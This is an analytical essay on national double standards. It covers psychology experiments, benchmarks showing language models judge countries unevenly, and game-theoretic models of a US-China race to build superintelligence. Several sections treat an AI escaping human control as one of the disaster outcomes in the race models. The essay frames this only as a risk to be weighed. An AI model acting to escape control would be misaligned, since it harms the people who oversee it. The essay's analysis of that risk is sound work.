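Urie Bronfenbrenner, an American psychologist who spoke Russian, travelled in the Soviet Union in 1960 and talked to ordinary people. In *The Mirror Image in Soviet-American Relations* (1961), he reported that they described the United States much as Americans described the Soviet Union. Each side thought the other was the aggressor, that the other's government exploited and deceived its people, and that most of them did not really support it. Each also thought the other could not be trusted and that its policy verged on madness.

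Bronfenbrenner's conversations were not an experiment, since he had no random sample and people in a one-party state had reasons to be careful with a foreigner. Matching accusations also don't show that both are false, because two neighbours may call each other thieves when only one steals. Critics of détente, the easing of tension between the two powers in the 1970s, objected to reasoning from such symmetry. In *The Mirror-Image Fallacy*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Baroch (1982) called détente an illusion and the convergence of the two systems a myth.

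In 1965, the American psychologist Stuart Oskamp made the comparison more systematically by asking American university students to rate similar or identical acts by the United States and the Soviet Union. They judged the two countries by different standards. *A factor-analytic study of the double standard in attitudes* (Oskamp and Hartry, 1968) then collected the views of 320 college freshmen on 50 acts that both countries had recently carried out. The students almost always rated the American acts favourably, but not the identical Soviet ones.

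Oskamp and Hartry also looked for groups of acts that students tended to rate alike. For both countries, the largest group consisted of warlike or hostile acts. The three smaller groups overlapped little between the countries, which suggests that students interpreted some acts differently depending on which country performed them. Because the acts were real, students may also have known something about their circumstances, which could have differed even where the descriptions matched.

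A later replication, *U.S. and Canadian Attitudes Toward International Interactions*, used some of Oskamp's statements and added newer ones. American and French-Canadian students both showed a double standard. The Canadian result matters because those students were not judging their own country, but they were citizens of an American ally, so they can't be treated as neutral observers.

### A dangerous car and a peace plan

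Keith Stanovich and Richard West ran an experiment about car safety rather than war in *On the failure of cognitive ability to predict myside and one-sided thinking biases* (2008). They told some American students that a particular German car was eight times more likely than a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash, and asked whether the United States should ban it. They told other students that the Ford Explorer, an American car, was eight times more dangerous in the same way, and asked whether Germany should ban it. About 78% supported the American ban on the German car, but only 51% supported the German ban on the American one.

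Because the danger was the same in both versions and a car has no motives, the gap of 27 percentage points is hard to explain as an inference about national character. But the versions differed in more than the car's nationality. The German car threatened people on the students' own roads, while the Ford threatened people abroad. Students also knew the Ford by name and may have doubted the statistic. Part of the gap could reflect students' concern for their own safety, which is also a kind of partiality but differs from thinking better of American products.

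Students with higher scores on college entrance tests showed about the same bias as the others. This fits a wider pattern found in the seven studies of *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* (Stanovich and West, 2008), in which many thinking biases did not correlate with cognitive ability. So the intelligence of people who make the race argument gives little assurance that they would judge it the same way if the countries were swapped.

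The experiments closest to international negotiation come from Israel. *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal* (Maoz, Ward and colleagues, 2002) studied the tendency to think less of a proposal because an adversary made it. In the first study, Israeli Jews read a real peace plan that Israelis had written. They rated it less favourably when the researchers attributed it to the Palestinians than to Israel's own government. In the second study, Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs both devalued a Palestinian plan when told it came from the other side.

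When the researchers attributed a proposal to the Israeli government, which was then dovish (inclined to compromise), Jewish hawks saw it as relatively bad for their own people and good for the adversary, but Jewish doves did not. The hawks distrusted their own nation's government, so the relevant "side" depended on politics as well as nationality.

An adversary's reaction to a proposal can affect how people judge it as much as the adversary's authorship can. In *The effect of news coverage concerning the opponents' reaction*, Israeli Jews read a news report about a concession that Israel had offered. They rated it more highly when told that the other side had rejected it than when told that the other side had accepted it. Israel was the author in both versions, so readers had no need to wonder about the author's motives.

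### Considering the opposite

In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston compared a request to be fair with a more specific request, as ways to keep people from judging evidence by which side it helps. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two studies, one finding that it deterred murder and one finding that it did not. In earlier work, people had praised the methods of whichever study agreed with them and had become more convinced of their original view.

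Telling one group to be as objective and unbiased as possible, like a judge or juror, made almost no difference to their bias. Another group had to ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result, and their bias largely disappeared. In a second experiment, on how people test their impressions of someone's personality, prompting people to think about the opposite possibility again worked better than asking them to be fair.

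The likely reason is that people who judge unfairly usually believe they are already fair, so they see nothing to change until the specific request gives them a comparison to make. A country swap involves a similar comparison, such as whether a report of secret Chinese military research would be equally convincing if it were about an American laboratory. However, Lord, Lepper and Preston did not test their method on judgements about countries, and the death penalty does not involve a foreign threat.

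Imagining the rival's point of view is a different exercise, and it may work less well. Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek ran parallel survey experiments in the United States and China for *Perspective-Taking and the Security Dilemma* (2024). A security dilemma arises when each side arms for defence and the other sees this as preparation for attack. They found evidence of this thinking among the public in both countries. Taking the other side's perspective did not reliably help, and could backfire when people felt the rival threatened their identity or goals.

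### When a different verdict is reasonable

The main objection to all these experiments is that a country's name carries information, so someone who judges the same act differently depending on which country performs it may be drawing a sensible conclusion about what the act means.

Suppose a hostile government is twice as likely as a peaceful one to move missiles towards a border. An observer thinks there is a 20% chance that country A is hostile and a 50% chance that country B is. If either country then moves missiles, the observer should double the odds that it is hostile, by Bayes' rule. For A, the odds rise from 1:4 to 1:2, or a 33% chance. For B, they rise from 1:1 to 2:1, or a 67% chance. The observer can therefore treat the same evidence in the same way and correctly reach different conclusions about the two countries.

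However, the verdicts depend on the 20% and 50% estimates. The difference between them is justified if the observer based them on each country's record, but if they came from a habit of trusting allies and suspecting rivals, the verdicts are biased too. An experiment that changes only the country's name cannot show which source the observer used.

The objection applies directly to peace plans. *Preferring balanced vs advantageous peace agreements* (2010), a study of Israeli attitudes towards a two-state solution, points out that when people are unsure what a proposal is worth, an opponent's support for it is relevant information. The opponent may have noticed a clause that favours its own side. Jews and Arabs could therefore both reasonably rate the other side's plan lower, because each group was asking what the plan would do for its own people. People make a mistake when they give the opponent's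 support too much weight, or keep relying on it after they have understood the terms. In their third study, Maoz and colleagues examined whether people interpreted the same terms differently depending on who had proposed them.

Questioning both sides is a better control when they are judging the same fact. Americans and Russians could not both be right that the other country was the aggressor and their own was not. Even then, the two publics had read different newspapers, so they might have disagreed because they had different information. The car question controls for inferred motives differently, by stating the danger and asking about an object that has no intentions.

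### Language models with the countries relabelled

Analysts now use language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to draft and judge arguments. A model's double standard about countries could therefore end up in a policy paper without its author noticing. Models are also easy to test, because a researcher can give one both versions of a text in separate sessions without the first affecting its response to the second.

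Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, changed only the supposed author of a statement. They collected 192,000 ratings by having four models rate their agreement with 4,800 short texts, each under ten descriptions of its source. The texts covered 24 subjects, from healthcare to the war in Ukraine. With no source given, the models mostly agreed with one another. When the prompt attributed the texts to "a person from China", all four models agreed with them less.

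The score fell most in DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, by 6.2% overall and by 24.4% on politics and international relations. In one case, DeepSeek gave a text supporting Taiwan's independence 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was a person from China. Its explanation was that a Chinese person should hold to the One-China principle, under which Taiwan is part of China. In this case at least, the model's "anti-Chinese" bias penalized a Chinese author for departing from Beijing's position. This was a clear error, since the author's nationality does not affect whether an argument for independence is sound.

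In *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025) gave four models two countries' conflicting accounts of the same historical event and asked which was correct. On events involving the United States and China, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini chose the American account 81% of the time and the Russian model GigaChat-Max chose it 71% of the time. Qwen2.5, a Chinese model, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick most often called the two accounts equally correct. As in the death penalty experiment, asking for an unbiased answer changed little. GPT-4o-mini then chose the American account 83% of the time.

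The researchers then swapped the labels, so that the American account carried China's name and the Chinese account carried America's. The models rejected both accounts much more often. If they had merely preferred one country's name, their choices should have followed the labels.

| Model | Called both accounts wrong, correct labels | Called both accounts wrong, exchanged labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7% | 43% |
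| Qwen2.5 72B | 0% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 76% |
| GigaChat-Max | 0% | 14% |

The obvious explanation is that exchanging the names made the text false, and the models' answers reflected its conflict with the history in their training data. This is a simple form of the objection from reasonable inference. The samples were also small, with 14 American-Chinese events and three answers to each. Experiments with invented events avoid the conflict with history but raise a similar problem about plausibility.

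In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) wrote 61 such scenarios about violations of international law, all set in the future with generic place names. They tested seven American, European and Chinese models on 5,600 pairs of prompts in which two countries swapped the roles of aggressor and victim. The models had to classify the crime, rate its severity, or defend one of the countries. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, then scored how unevenly each pair of answers treated the countries, from 0 to 15.

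The most useful control was a set of country pairs for which national bias should be weak, including France and Germany, and invented countries such as Estrygon and Barataria. All seven models treated real rivals more unevenly than these pairs, by 0.5 to 2.1 points. A second control measured noise by rewording the opening sentence of a prompt about real rivals without changing the countries. This produced an average difference of 2.5 points, compared with 3.8 from swapping the countries, so about two-thirds of the apparent double standard was ordinary variation between two long answers.

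Some of the remainder came from how plausible the models judged a scenario to be. In one scenario, an air force drops a 2,000-pound bomb on an apartment building to kill a single suspected militant. The Chinese model Qwen3.5-397B analysed the case directly when Saudi Arabia bombed Yemenis, but corrected the premise when Yemen bombed Saudis. The correction may be accurate, but the user who asks about Yemen still gets a different answer. Telling the models to accept the stated facts made both Qwen models more even-handed. Abboud and colleagues acknowledge that using invented countries cannot fully separate prejudice from background knowledge or from a developer's safety rules.

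For the United States and China, 202 of the 266 pairs of answers treated one country better, and 76% of those favoured the United States. The 76% partly depends on Claude, the American model that did the scoring. In a smaller sample, the share favouring the United States fell from 79% to 54% when the researchers hid the countries' names from Claude. The experiment cannot show whether hiding the names removed Claude's prejudice or facts that Claude was right to consider.

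### American and Chinese models

The studies so far mostly find that models of different origins lean the same way, but a direct comparison found a difference. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models*, asked five Chinese models, five American and one European about seven topics disputed between China and the United States. They kept the countries in place and reversed the claim. For example, a model had to say whether an American commitment to defend Taiwan would preserve stability more than undermine it, and then whether it would undermine stability more than preserve it. A model that agrees with both statements shows a tendency to agree, and its answers cancel out.

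On a scale from −2 (most favourable to China) to +2 (most favourable to the United States), the Chinese models averaged −0.75 and all five scored below zero. The American models averaged +0.12, with scores on both sides of zero. The gap between the groups was 1.5 points on Taiwan and only 0.14 on the role of the dollar. The language of the questions mattered about as much as the models' country of origin. Asking in Mandarin moved all 11 models towards China's side, by 0.84 points on average, while asking in Portuguese moved them by only 0.12.

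An analyst in Beijing and one in Washington could therefore each ask a local model about Taiwan in their own language and find their own government's view confirmed. The scale does not show which answer is better, since zero is only the midpoint between two positions and the truth may lie elsewhere. The comparison also included only one model per developer, so differences in model size or training method may account for part of the gap.

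Models also give different advice to different governments. In the *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), models recommended cooperation more than 75% of the time to every country examined, but gave uncooperative advice to Russia, China and India more often than to the United States and Britain. They were also typically less likely to advise Russia and China to intervene abroad. The countries examined have different alliances and options, so identical advice might serve them poorly.

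Choi, Choi and Jang (2026), in *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines*, start from this last point. They argue that individuals have a moral claim to equal treatment, but that countries really do behave differently. They define bias as the gap between how a country actually behaves and how a model represents it. By this definition, a model is unbiased if its answer about each country is accurate, even if the answers differ.

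The researchers' best test uses 66 draft resolutions that the United Nations Security Council did not adopt. Four models, including a Chinese one, voted on each draft as the representative of a permanent member, and the researchers compared these votes with the real ones. All four models made the United States, Britain and France more supportive of the drafts than they had been. GPT-4o-mini made China much less supportive than it had been, while the other three made it slightly more supportive. Since the real votes are on record, a reasonable inference from each country's past should have brought the models closer to them. The errors in favour of the Western members are therefore good evidence of bias, or at least of ignorance that happens to favour one side.

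Another of their tests is weaker. They took resolutions that had passed, told the models that one permanent member had vetoed each of them, and asked which member had most likely done so. Three of the four models named Russia most often. Choi and colleagues count this as bias because nobody had vetoed the resolutions. But the models had to guess, and a well-informed person would often guess Russia too, because it has used its veto more than any other permanent member.

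None of these studies tested the race argument itself, and no other published experiment appears to have done so, but existing methods could be adapted for one. Participants from the United States, China and a third country such as Brazil would each read one version of the argument, naming either the United States or China as the country that must win. Half of each group would also read the same checked facts about both governments and both countries' AI developers. If the facts led Americans and Chinese to similar verdicts, much of their original disagreement probably came from what each group had assumed about the two countries. If each group still preferred its own country, loyalty would be a more likely explanation.

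## Premises that fit either country: decisive advantage, a rival who will not stop, and the value of a lead

Even without such an experiment, anyone can work out how much of the race argument fits either country. The premises about decisive advantage, the rival and the lead do not involve elections, censorship or laboratory safety, so they should be about as true of China as of the United States, unless evidence about Chinese conduct shows otherwise.

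### The view from Beijing

Aschenbrenner writes in *Situational Awareness* that those who have superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't". This version of the advantage premise names no country, so a Chinese official who believed it would have the same reason as an American one to fear coming second. The official could also read what Americans propose to do after winning, such as Amodei's "eternal 1991", which alludes to the year the Soviet Communist Party lost power and the Soviet Union broke up. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) cites the phrase as a clear reason for Beijing and Moscow to worry about their security.

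Some people in China have drawn that kind of conclusion. After Anthropic gave selected partners its Mythos Preview model in April 2026, a Chinese cybersecurity analyst wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had mounted "a fully automatic Gatling gun". Amodei later used almost the same image, of medieval swordsmen facing Marines, to explain why America must not fall behind. Anthropic quotes the unnamed analyst to show how far ahead American models are. To a Chinese reader, the same remark is a reason to build comparable models. The analyst was expressing alarm, though, and did not go so far as to argue for Chinese supremacy.

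The premise gives both countries a reason to avoid losing, but racing is not the only way to do that. A country that is behind can also try to slow the leader by treaty, theft, sabotage or attack.

### One race, two games

Whether two governments that both fear losing must race depends on how much harm they expect a race to do. Game theorists study such choices with a payoff table, which lists what each side gets from every combination of choices. Suppose each government can race or hold back. Each values a safe victory at 10, a balance in which neither side builds superintelligence at 6, and domination by the rival at 0. Disaster, meaning a war or an AI that escapes control, is also worth 0. If both race, each has an even chance of winning.

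Suppose also that the risk of disaster is 10% when one country races and 20% when both do. A lone racer's expected payoff is then 0.9 × 10 = 9. When both race, each country's expected payoff is 0.8 × 0.5 × 10 = 4. Each cell below gives Washington's payoff and then Beijing's.

| | Beijing holds back | Beijing races |
|---|---|---|
| Washington holds back | 6, 6 | 0, 9 |
| Washington races | 9, 0 | 4, 4 |

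Washington does better by racing whatever Beijing does, since it gets 9 rather than 6 if Beijing holds back and 4 rather than 0 if Beijing races. The same is true of Beijing, so both race and get 4, although both would have preferred the 6 they would get if neither raced. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and people who call the race unavoidable usually have something like it in mind.

Now raise the risk of disaster to 50% for a lone racer and 60% when both race, and leave everything else alone.

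| | Beijing holds back | Beijing races |
|---|---|---|
| Washington holds back | 6, 6 | 0, 5 |
| Washington races | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

If Beijing holds back, Washington now gets 6 by also holding back and only 5 by racing. If Beijing races, Washington still does better by racing, which gets it 2 instead of 0. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, or a trust dilemma. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, and either will go after a hare if he doubts that the other will stay. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, so the outcome depends on what each side expects of the other. With these numbers, Washington should hold back if it thinks Beijing is more than two-thirds likely to do so.

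Exchanging the countries' names changes neither table. The choice between them depends on beliefs about how dangerous a race is and how much dominance is worth. A government that values balance at 6 will match a rival's restraint only if racing alone carries more than a 40% risk of disaster. That threshold is high, but it falls to 5% for a government that mainly wants to avoid domination and so values balance at 9.5. It also falls if disaster is much worse than domination. With disaster at −100 and balance at 6, a 4% risk is enough. With these values, if the risk were 5% with one country racing and 10% with two, a government would do better to hold back even while its rival raced.

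*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) derives a prisoner's dilemma by measuring a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so a country that pauses alone always loses security. The formula leaves out the risk of disaster, so the result is the same however high that risk is. The paper justifies this omission by treating defeat by a rival as an immediate danger and misaligned AI as a future one. That justification was easier to accept when both dangers seemed distant. Root (2026) adds such risks to the game in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

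A single table also leaves out governments' ability to watch each other and change course. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that continuously adjust their speed while safety research advances at a steady rate. Whenever the more advanced firm's AI gets ahead of the safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. They compare flat-out racing with pacing, in which the leader stops at a chosen distance beyond the safety research and waits. At low risk, racing is stable and lasting restraint is not. At middling risk, either is stable, as in the stag hunt, and at high risk, racing is no longer stable. Faster safety research and more patient firms also favour pacing. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the United States and China.

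### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argue that the usual reasons for racing already imply a stag hunt. They work out what else would follow from two assumptions in the race argument. The first is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and the second is that governments are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival.

The earliest danger is war. If an American project threatened to make China's nuclear deterrent useless, Beijing would have reason to stop it before it was finished. It might try a cyberattack or a limited strike on data centres and chip factories, hoping that the conflict would not escalate. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways Washington might escape this danger. China might not realise what was coming, but then Washington would have nobody to race. Washington might try to keep the project secret, but its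 construction sites, electricity use and supply chains would give it away. Or China might hold off because it still expected to win, but then the race would be close and the leader would have no time for caution. The last case is a problem for the lead premise, because a lead long enough to allow a pause may also be long enough to provoke an attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

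A project that avoided war would still have to keep control of its AI. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is in general, but they argue that the premise of decisive advantage makes it both worse and more likely. It would be worse because the AI could defeat every army. It would be more likely because the AI would give a decisive advantage only if its abilities rose too fast for rivals to copy, which is also when engineers would have the least time to learn how to control it. Even an obedient AI would give a few people in the country that built it enormous power.

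A Chinese project that threatened the American deterrent would face the same dangers, so if the argument is sound, both governments have reason to follow it.

The main reply is that an unmatched rival is worse than a race, and Katzke and Futerman illustrate this themselves. Suppose Washington sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and a 20% chance that China will build one if Washington holds back. A Chinese superintelligence would end in either loss of control or Chinese dominance. If Washington counts both as ruin, building carries a 10% chance of ruin and holding back carries a 20% chance, so a government that cares only about survival would build. An agreement would change that decision only if it cut the chance of a Chinese project below 10%.

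So racing is self-defeating compared with an agreement that both sides keep, but not necessarily compared with stopping alone. Aschenbrenner thinks no such agreement is available, because a few months of secret work could be decisive. Katzke and Futerman answer that an agreement can work even if verification is far from perfect, since a rational government would cheat only if it expected the other to cheat. In their illustrative table, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side and mutual racing 1, while a country that races against a restrained rival gets 2 and leaves the rival with 0. With those payoffs, restraint is the better choice if the chance that the rival will also hold back is more than one-ninth, compared with two-thirds in the stag hunt above. The thresholds differ only because the two tables assume different advantages of restraint over racing, and neither table's payoffs were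 measured.

They also expect a superintelligence project to need data centres so large that the other side could hardly miss them. They concede that this would change if developers could spread training across many sites or make it much cheaper.

### Would China race whatever America did?

The premise that a rival will not stop is in effect a claim about China's payoffs. It says that China would race even if America held back, as in the prisoner's dilemma. If that is true of one country, both will race, because the other would do worse by holding back alone, even if its own payoffs were those of a stag hunt.

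Evidence suggests that China is competing hard. Anthropic cites tens of billions of dollars in state funding for AI and chips, and military strategists who hope AI will let China's army catch up with America's and then surpass it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes how the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued against a pause by pointing to Alibaba's chief executive, who had announced a roadmap towards superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion.

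But both games predict that a country will race when its rival is racing. The United States has never held back, so China's spending shows little about what China would do if it did. Some of China's conduct doesn't look like racing, and that conduct is more informative.

In December 2025, Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell China its H200 chips, which were more powerful than those it had allowed before. Chinese authorities discouraged purchases and held up imports. A government that expected superintelligence within two years would presumably have taken every good chip it could get, whereas one that expected a longer, slower competition might turn them away to protect its own chipmakers. Chinese companies were more eager for the chips than their government was. An executive at one of them, quoted by Anthropic, called the effect of American chips on China's AI development "huge, really huge".

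China's AI+ programme, announced in 2025, aims to spread AI through industry, public services and everyday devices. Anthropic treats this as another way to compete, since a country that adopts AI quickly could make up for weaker models. That may be right, but a government can want AI in every factory without racing to build superintelligence, and the US government promotes adoption too.

China has also proposed international rules, in its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 and in a 2025 plan for a World AI Cooperation Organization. In the 2023 text, China objects to exclusive blocs and technological monopolies that hold other countries back. This is the official Chinese counterpart to American warnings about Chinese leadership, though it opposes dominance by any country and does not demand it for China. Any country that is behind has an interest in making this objection, and the United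 States might well make it too if it were trailing. Neither proposal commits China to stop at any level of capability, so they are weak evidence that it would accept a binding limit.

A Chinese analyst could make the same argument in reverse, that the United States will race whatever China does, and cite the export controls, the White House's call for "unquestioned and unchallenged" dominance and the spending of American companies. This evidence has the same weakness as Anthropic's, because Washington has never faced a China that held back either. On the present record, the premise that the rival will not stop is therefore close to symmetric, being equally doubtful in both directions. A government that races because it accepts the premise also helps make the other government's version of it true.

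Amodei has softened his own version. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes slowing the growth of AI capabilities in three steps, the last of which is an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. In December, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026), he still opposed an American pause without China and put the chance of China joining one at "very low", but added that "we should try". He thought it more realistic that Western controls would slow China from outside while the CCP limited AI at home because it threatened the party's rule. Aschenbrenner had mentioned the possibility of the CCP limiting AI in 2024 and said he wouldn't count on it. If the CCP did so, China would have slowed for its own reasons, which the rival premise rules out.

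Each side may be waiting for the other, as in a stag hunt. The Center for American Progress, another think tank, warned before an AI meeting in September 2026 that key groups might not take up coordinated pacing until Washington, Beijing or both treated it as at least possible. A report from IFP recommends using the existing US-Chinese dialogue on AI to prepare guidelines and ways to check compliance. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an agreement under which the two countries would lead a coalition to restrict large training runs and dangerous research. They make verification central because neither side trusts the other.

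### Racing to the precipice

The premise about the value of a lead has a formal model behind it that is older than any of the essays. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, μ. It then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

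Each team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader's safety level is s, the runner-up must lower its own to s − Δ to draw level. If it wins that way, its expected payoff is also s − Δ, the probability that its project succeeds. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). The two payoffs are equal when s = Δ/e. At that level of safety the runner-up gains nothing by overtaking, so the leader can be that careful and still win. If Δ/e is above 1, the leader can choose complete safety and still win.

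| Lead over the runner-up | Risk of disaster, enmity 0.5 | Risk of disaster, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0% | 20% |

This supports the lead premise, but once the lead equals the enmity, a longer lead adds no safety. Enmity also matters as much as the lead, so a country that lengthens its lead by 50% through measures that make its rival 50% more hostile ends up no safer. Export controls could plausibly have both effects.

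Armstrong and colleagues also found that the risk of disaster can rise when teams know more about capabilities. With two teams, maximum enmity and μ = 2, the risk is zero if neither team knows any capability, even its own. It rises to 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and to 42% if both teams know both capabilities, because a leader who sees a close rival cuts precautions. Halving the enmity in that last case reduces the risk to 23%. At low enmity, the risk can be lower when teams know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own.

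Unlike Armstrong, Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds if it can hide new capabilities until release. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose their safety once and cannot react, whereas the firms in the later model can. Governments can also react, so the later result is probably the better guide to an agreement between Washington and Beijing.

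In Armstrong's model, more teams usually mean more danger, and several of the leading teams are American. An American lead over China does not put OpenAI ahead of Google. The model also has no variable for nationality, so a Chinese team with the same lead and the same enmity would take the same precautions.

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between a safe move, which advanced them one step, and an unsafe move, which advanced them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe moves raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end. The results did not support the planned hypotheses. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference, and people's attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. In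 an exploratory analysis of 338 participants, players tended to choose the unsafe move less often when they were ahead and more often when they had fallen behind. They were also more likely to choose it if their opponent had just done so. The effect of position was statistically fragile, and the risk fell only on the player who took it, whereas an escaped AI would endanger both sides.

The experiment suggests that a lead makes the leader more careful and the follower less so. The model in Roussel and colleagues' paper shows the same split between two states that can either pause or race with a 15% risk of disaster. In a level, winner-takes-all race with little technical uncertainty, a state would pause alone only if disaster were at least 8.9 times as bad as a safe win is good. For a state with an 88% chance of winning (if both made the same choice), that threshold falls to 1.4 times. A state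 in a level race would match its rival's pause if disaster were at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. For a state that is far behind, this second threshold rises to 3.6 times, because a country that expects to lose anyway has more to gain by gambling.

This counts against Anthropic's claim that the prospects for engaging China on safety are best when the United States is far ahead. Roussel and colleagues write that the temptation to sprint peaks near parity, but under their formulas a mutual pause is also easiest to sustain at exact parity. A large lead might still give Washington leverage that the model leaves out, such as technology to offer in return for restraint.

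### Three months, two years, five years

The length of a lead is a quantity, so Bostrom and Ord's original reversal test applies to it. Anthropic wants an American lead of 12 to 24 months, so applying the test means asking whether five years would be better and whether three months would be worse.

Anthropic would probably say yes to both. In its favourable scenario for 2028, the United States is 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is still growing. The paper presents this range as what policymakers may be able to secure and never calls it ideal, so the test gives no reason to suspect status quo bias. However, the test does show that the argument has no stated upper limit on the lead.

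How long a lead needs to be depends on what it is for. A three-month lead is too short for the six-month pause that Aschenbrenner imagines, but a 12-month lead would cover it twice and a five-year lead ten times. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. Spending that much time would use up almost all of a lead of 12 to 24 months. A five-year lead would be more than enough if alignment took one year, but Anthropic's target would be too low if it took four.

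Other considerations favour a shorter lead. A rival five years behind has more reason to attack, or to gamble on an unsafe system, than one three months behind. Five years without a competitor would also give the leading government time to misuse its power. Someone who thought a lead of 12 to 24 months was about right could cite these dangers, but would then have to explain why that range best balances them against the benefits of a longer lead.

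A three-month lead would be worse than a longer one for anyone whose main fear is a rushed and uncontrolled AI. But a Chinese official who believes the advantage premise would find an American lead of three months far less frightening than one of five years.

If the lead premise is right, a Chinese lead would give developers as much room for caution as an American lead of the same length. That room is smallest when the two countries are level and grows as either pulls ahead, so someone who cared only about caution would want whichever country was ahead to extend its lead. The lead premise is therefore symmetric. To argue against a Chinese lead, a writer has to add that Chinese developers would not use the time as carefully, or that their government would do worse things with the resulting AI.

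A country with a lead also may not use the extra time to manage risks. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* include extending the American lead "to buy more time to manage risks". But a leader that paused would see its lead shrink unless it also slowed its rival, and in Anthropic's scenario the lead grows. The existing American lead has not been enough to make companies slow down. In Amodei's second step, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits, which they would hardly need to do if being ahead of China made them careful. AsiaOne reports that in December 2026 Anthropic announced its own measures, including a wait before it uses a new model to help build the next. The wait is 14 days, a small part of a lead of several months.

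### Slow armies and fast software

A lead of 12 months matters only if a country can turn better models into power within about 12 months, and Ding doubts that one can. He has been hearing since 2017 that AGI is two years away. In ChinAI, he points out that in January 2025 Amodei expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, and that by May 2026 Anthropic's date was 2028.

His larger objection is that diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy or an army, is slow. He found this slow pace for electricity and for more than ten other general-purpose technologies. He also doubts that China would adopt AI faster than the United States if its models caught up. China has strong cloud computing companies, but its businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate. If AI takes a decade to change national power, the drawbacks of export controls matter more, because China will have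 had time to build its own chip industry and move its supply chains beyond the reach of the controls.

Ding also doubts that a large American lead would make AI safer, and cites Armstrong and colleagues. But the passage he quotes is about adding teams to the race when each knows only its own capability. Their model mostly supports Anthropic on the length of a lead. Ding is more convincing when he says that tighter chip controls would undermine cooperation with China, especially if devices on the chips could one day help verify an agreement.

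One reader of ChinAI replied that Ding had not taken seriously the prospect of AI improving massively in a short time. Anthropic argues that a lead in computing power compounds, because it lets a company run more experiments and find better algorithms, and because AI models do a growing share of that work. Short deadlines have become harder to dismiss since Ding joked about them in May 2026. By September, Amodei was reporting that AI had advanced drastically faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors.

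But faster invention does not guarantee faster adoption. Ding describes three OpenAI engineers who built a software product without writing any of the code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up "AI slop", and they had to redefine their jobs. An army has far more people to retrain. AI could also speed up adoption by rewriting old software or planning the reorganisation, but it can't quickly replace factories or trained crews.

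Diffusion is likely to be fastest where the work is all software. With access to Mythos Preview, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025, and an attacker with the same model would not need a factory to use it. Ding reads the episode as a wake-up call, but adds that many of the systems tested were fairly well defended. A lead of months, whether American or Chinese, could therefore matter a great deal in hacking and AI research but much less for the tanks, aircraft and missile defences in Aschenbrenner's Gulf War comparison.

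If Ding is right about the pace, winning is worth less and a pause is easier to agree on. In Roussel and colleagues' model, when the winner takes all (an advantage of 1), two evenly matched states would both pause once the harm from a disaster reaches 1.6 times the value of a safe win. When the winner's advantage is 0.7, that threshold falls to 0.8 times.

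## Whether a democracy would use powerful AI better

If a long lead would be as useful to Beijing as to Washington, a reader from neither country needs another reason to care which one gets it. The strongest is the government premise, which can be stated without naming either country. A single ruler is less likely to use powerful AI to make his own aims permanent where voters can remove their leaders and where courts and a free press can obstruct them.

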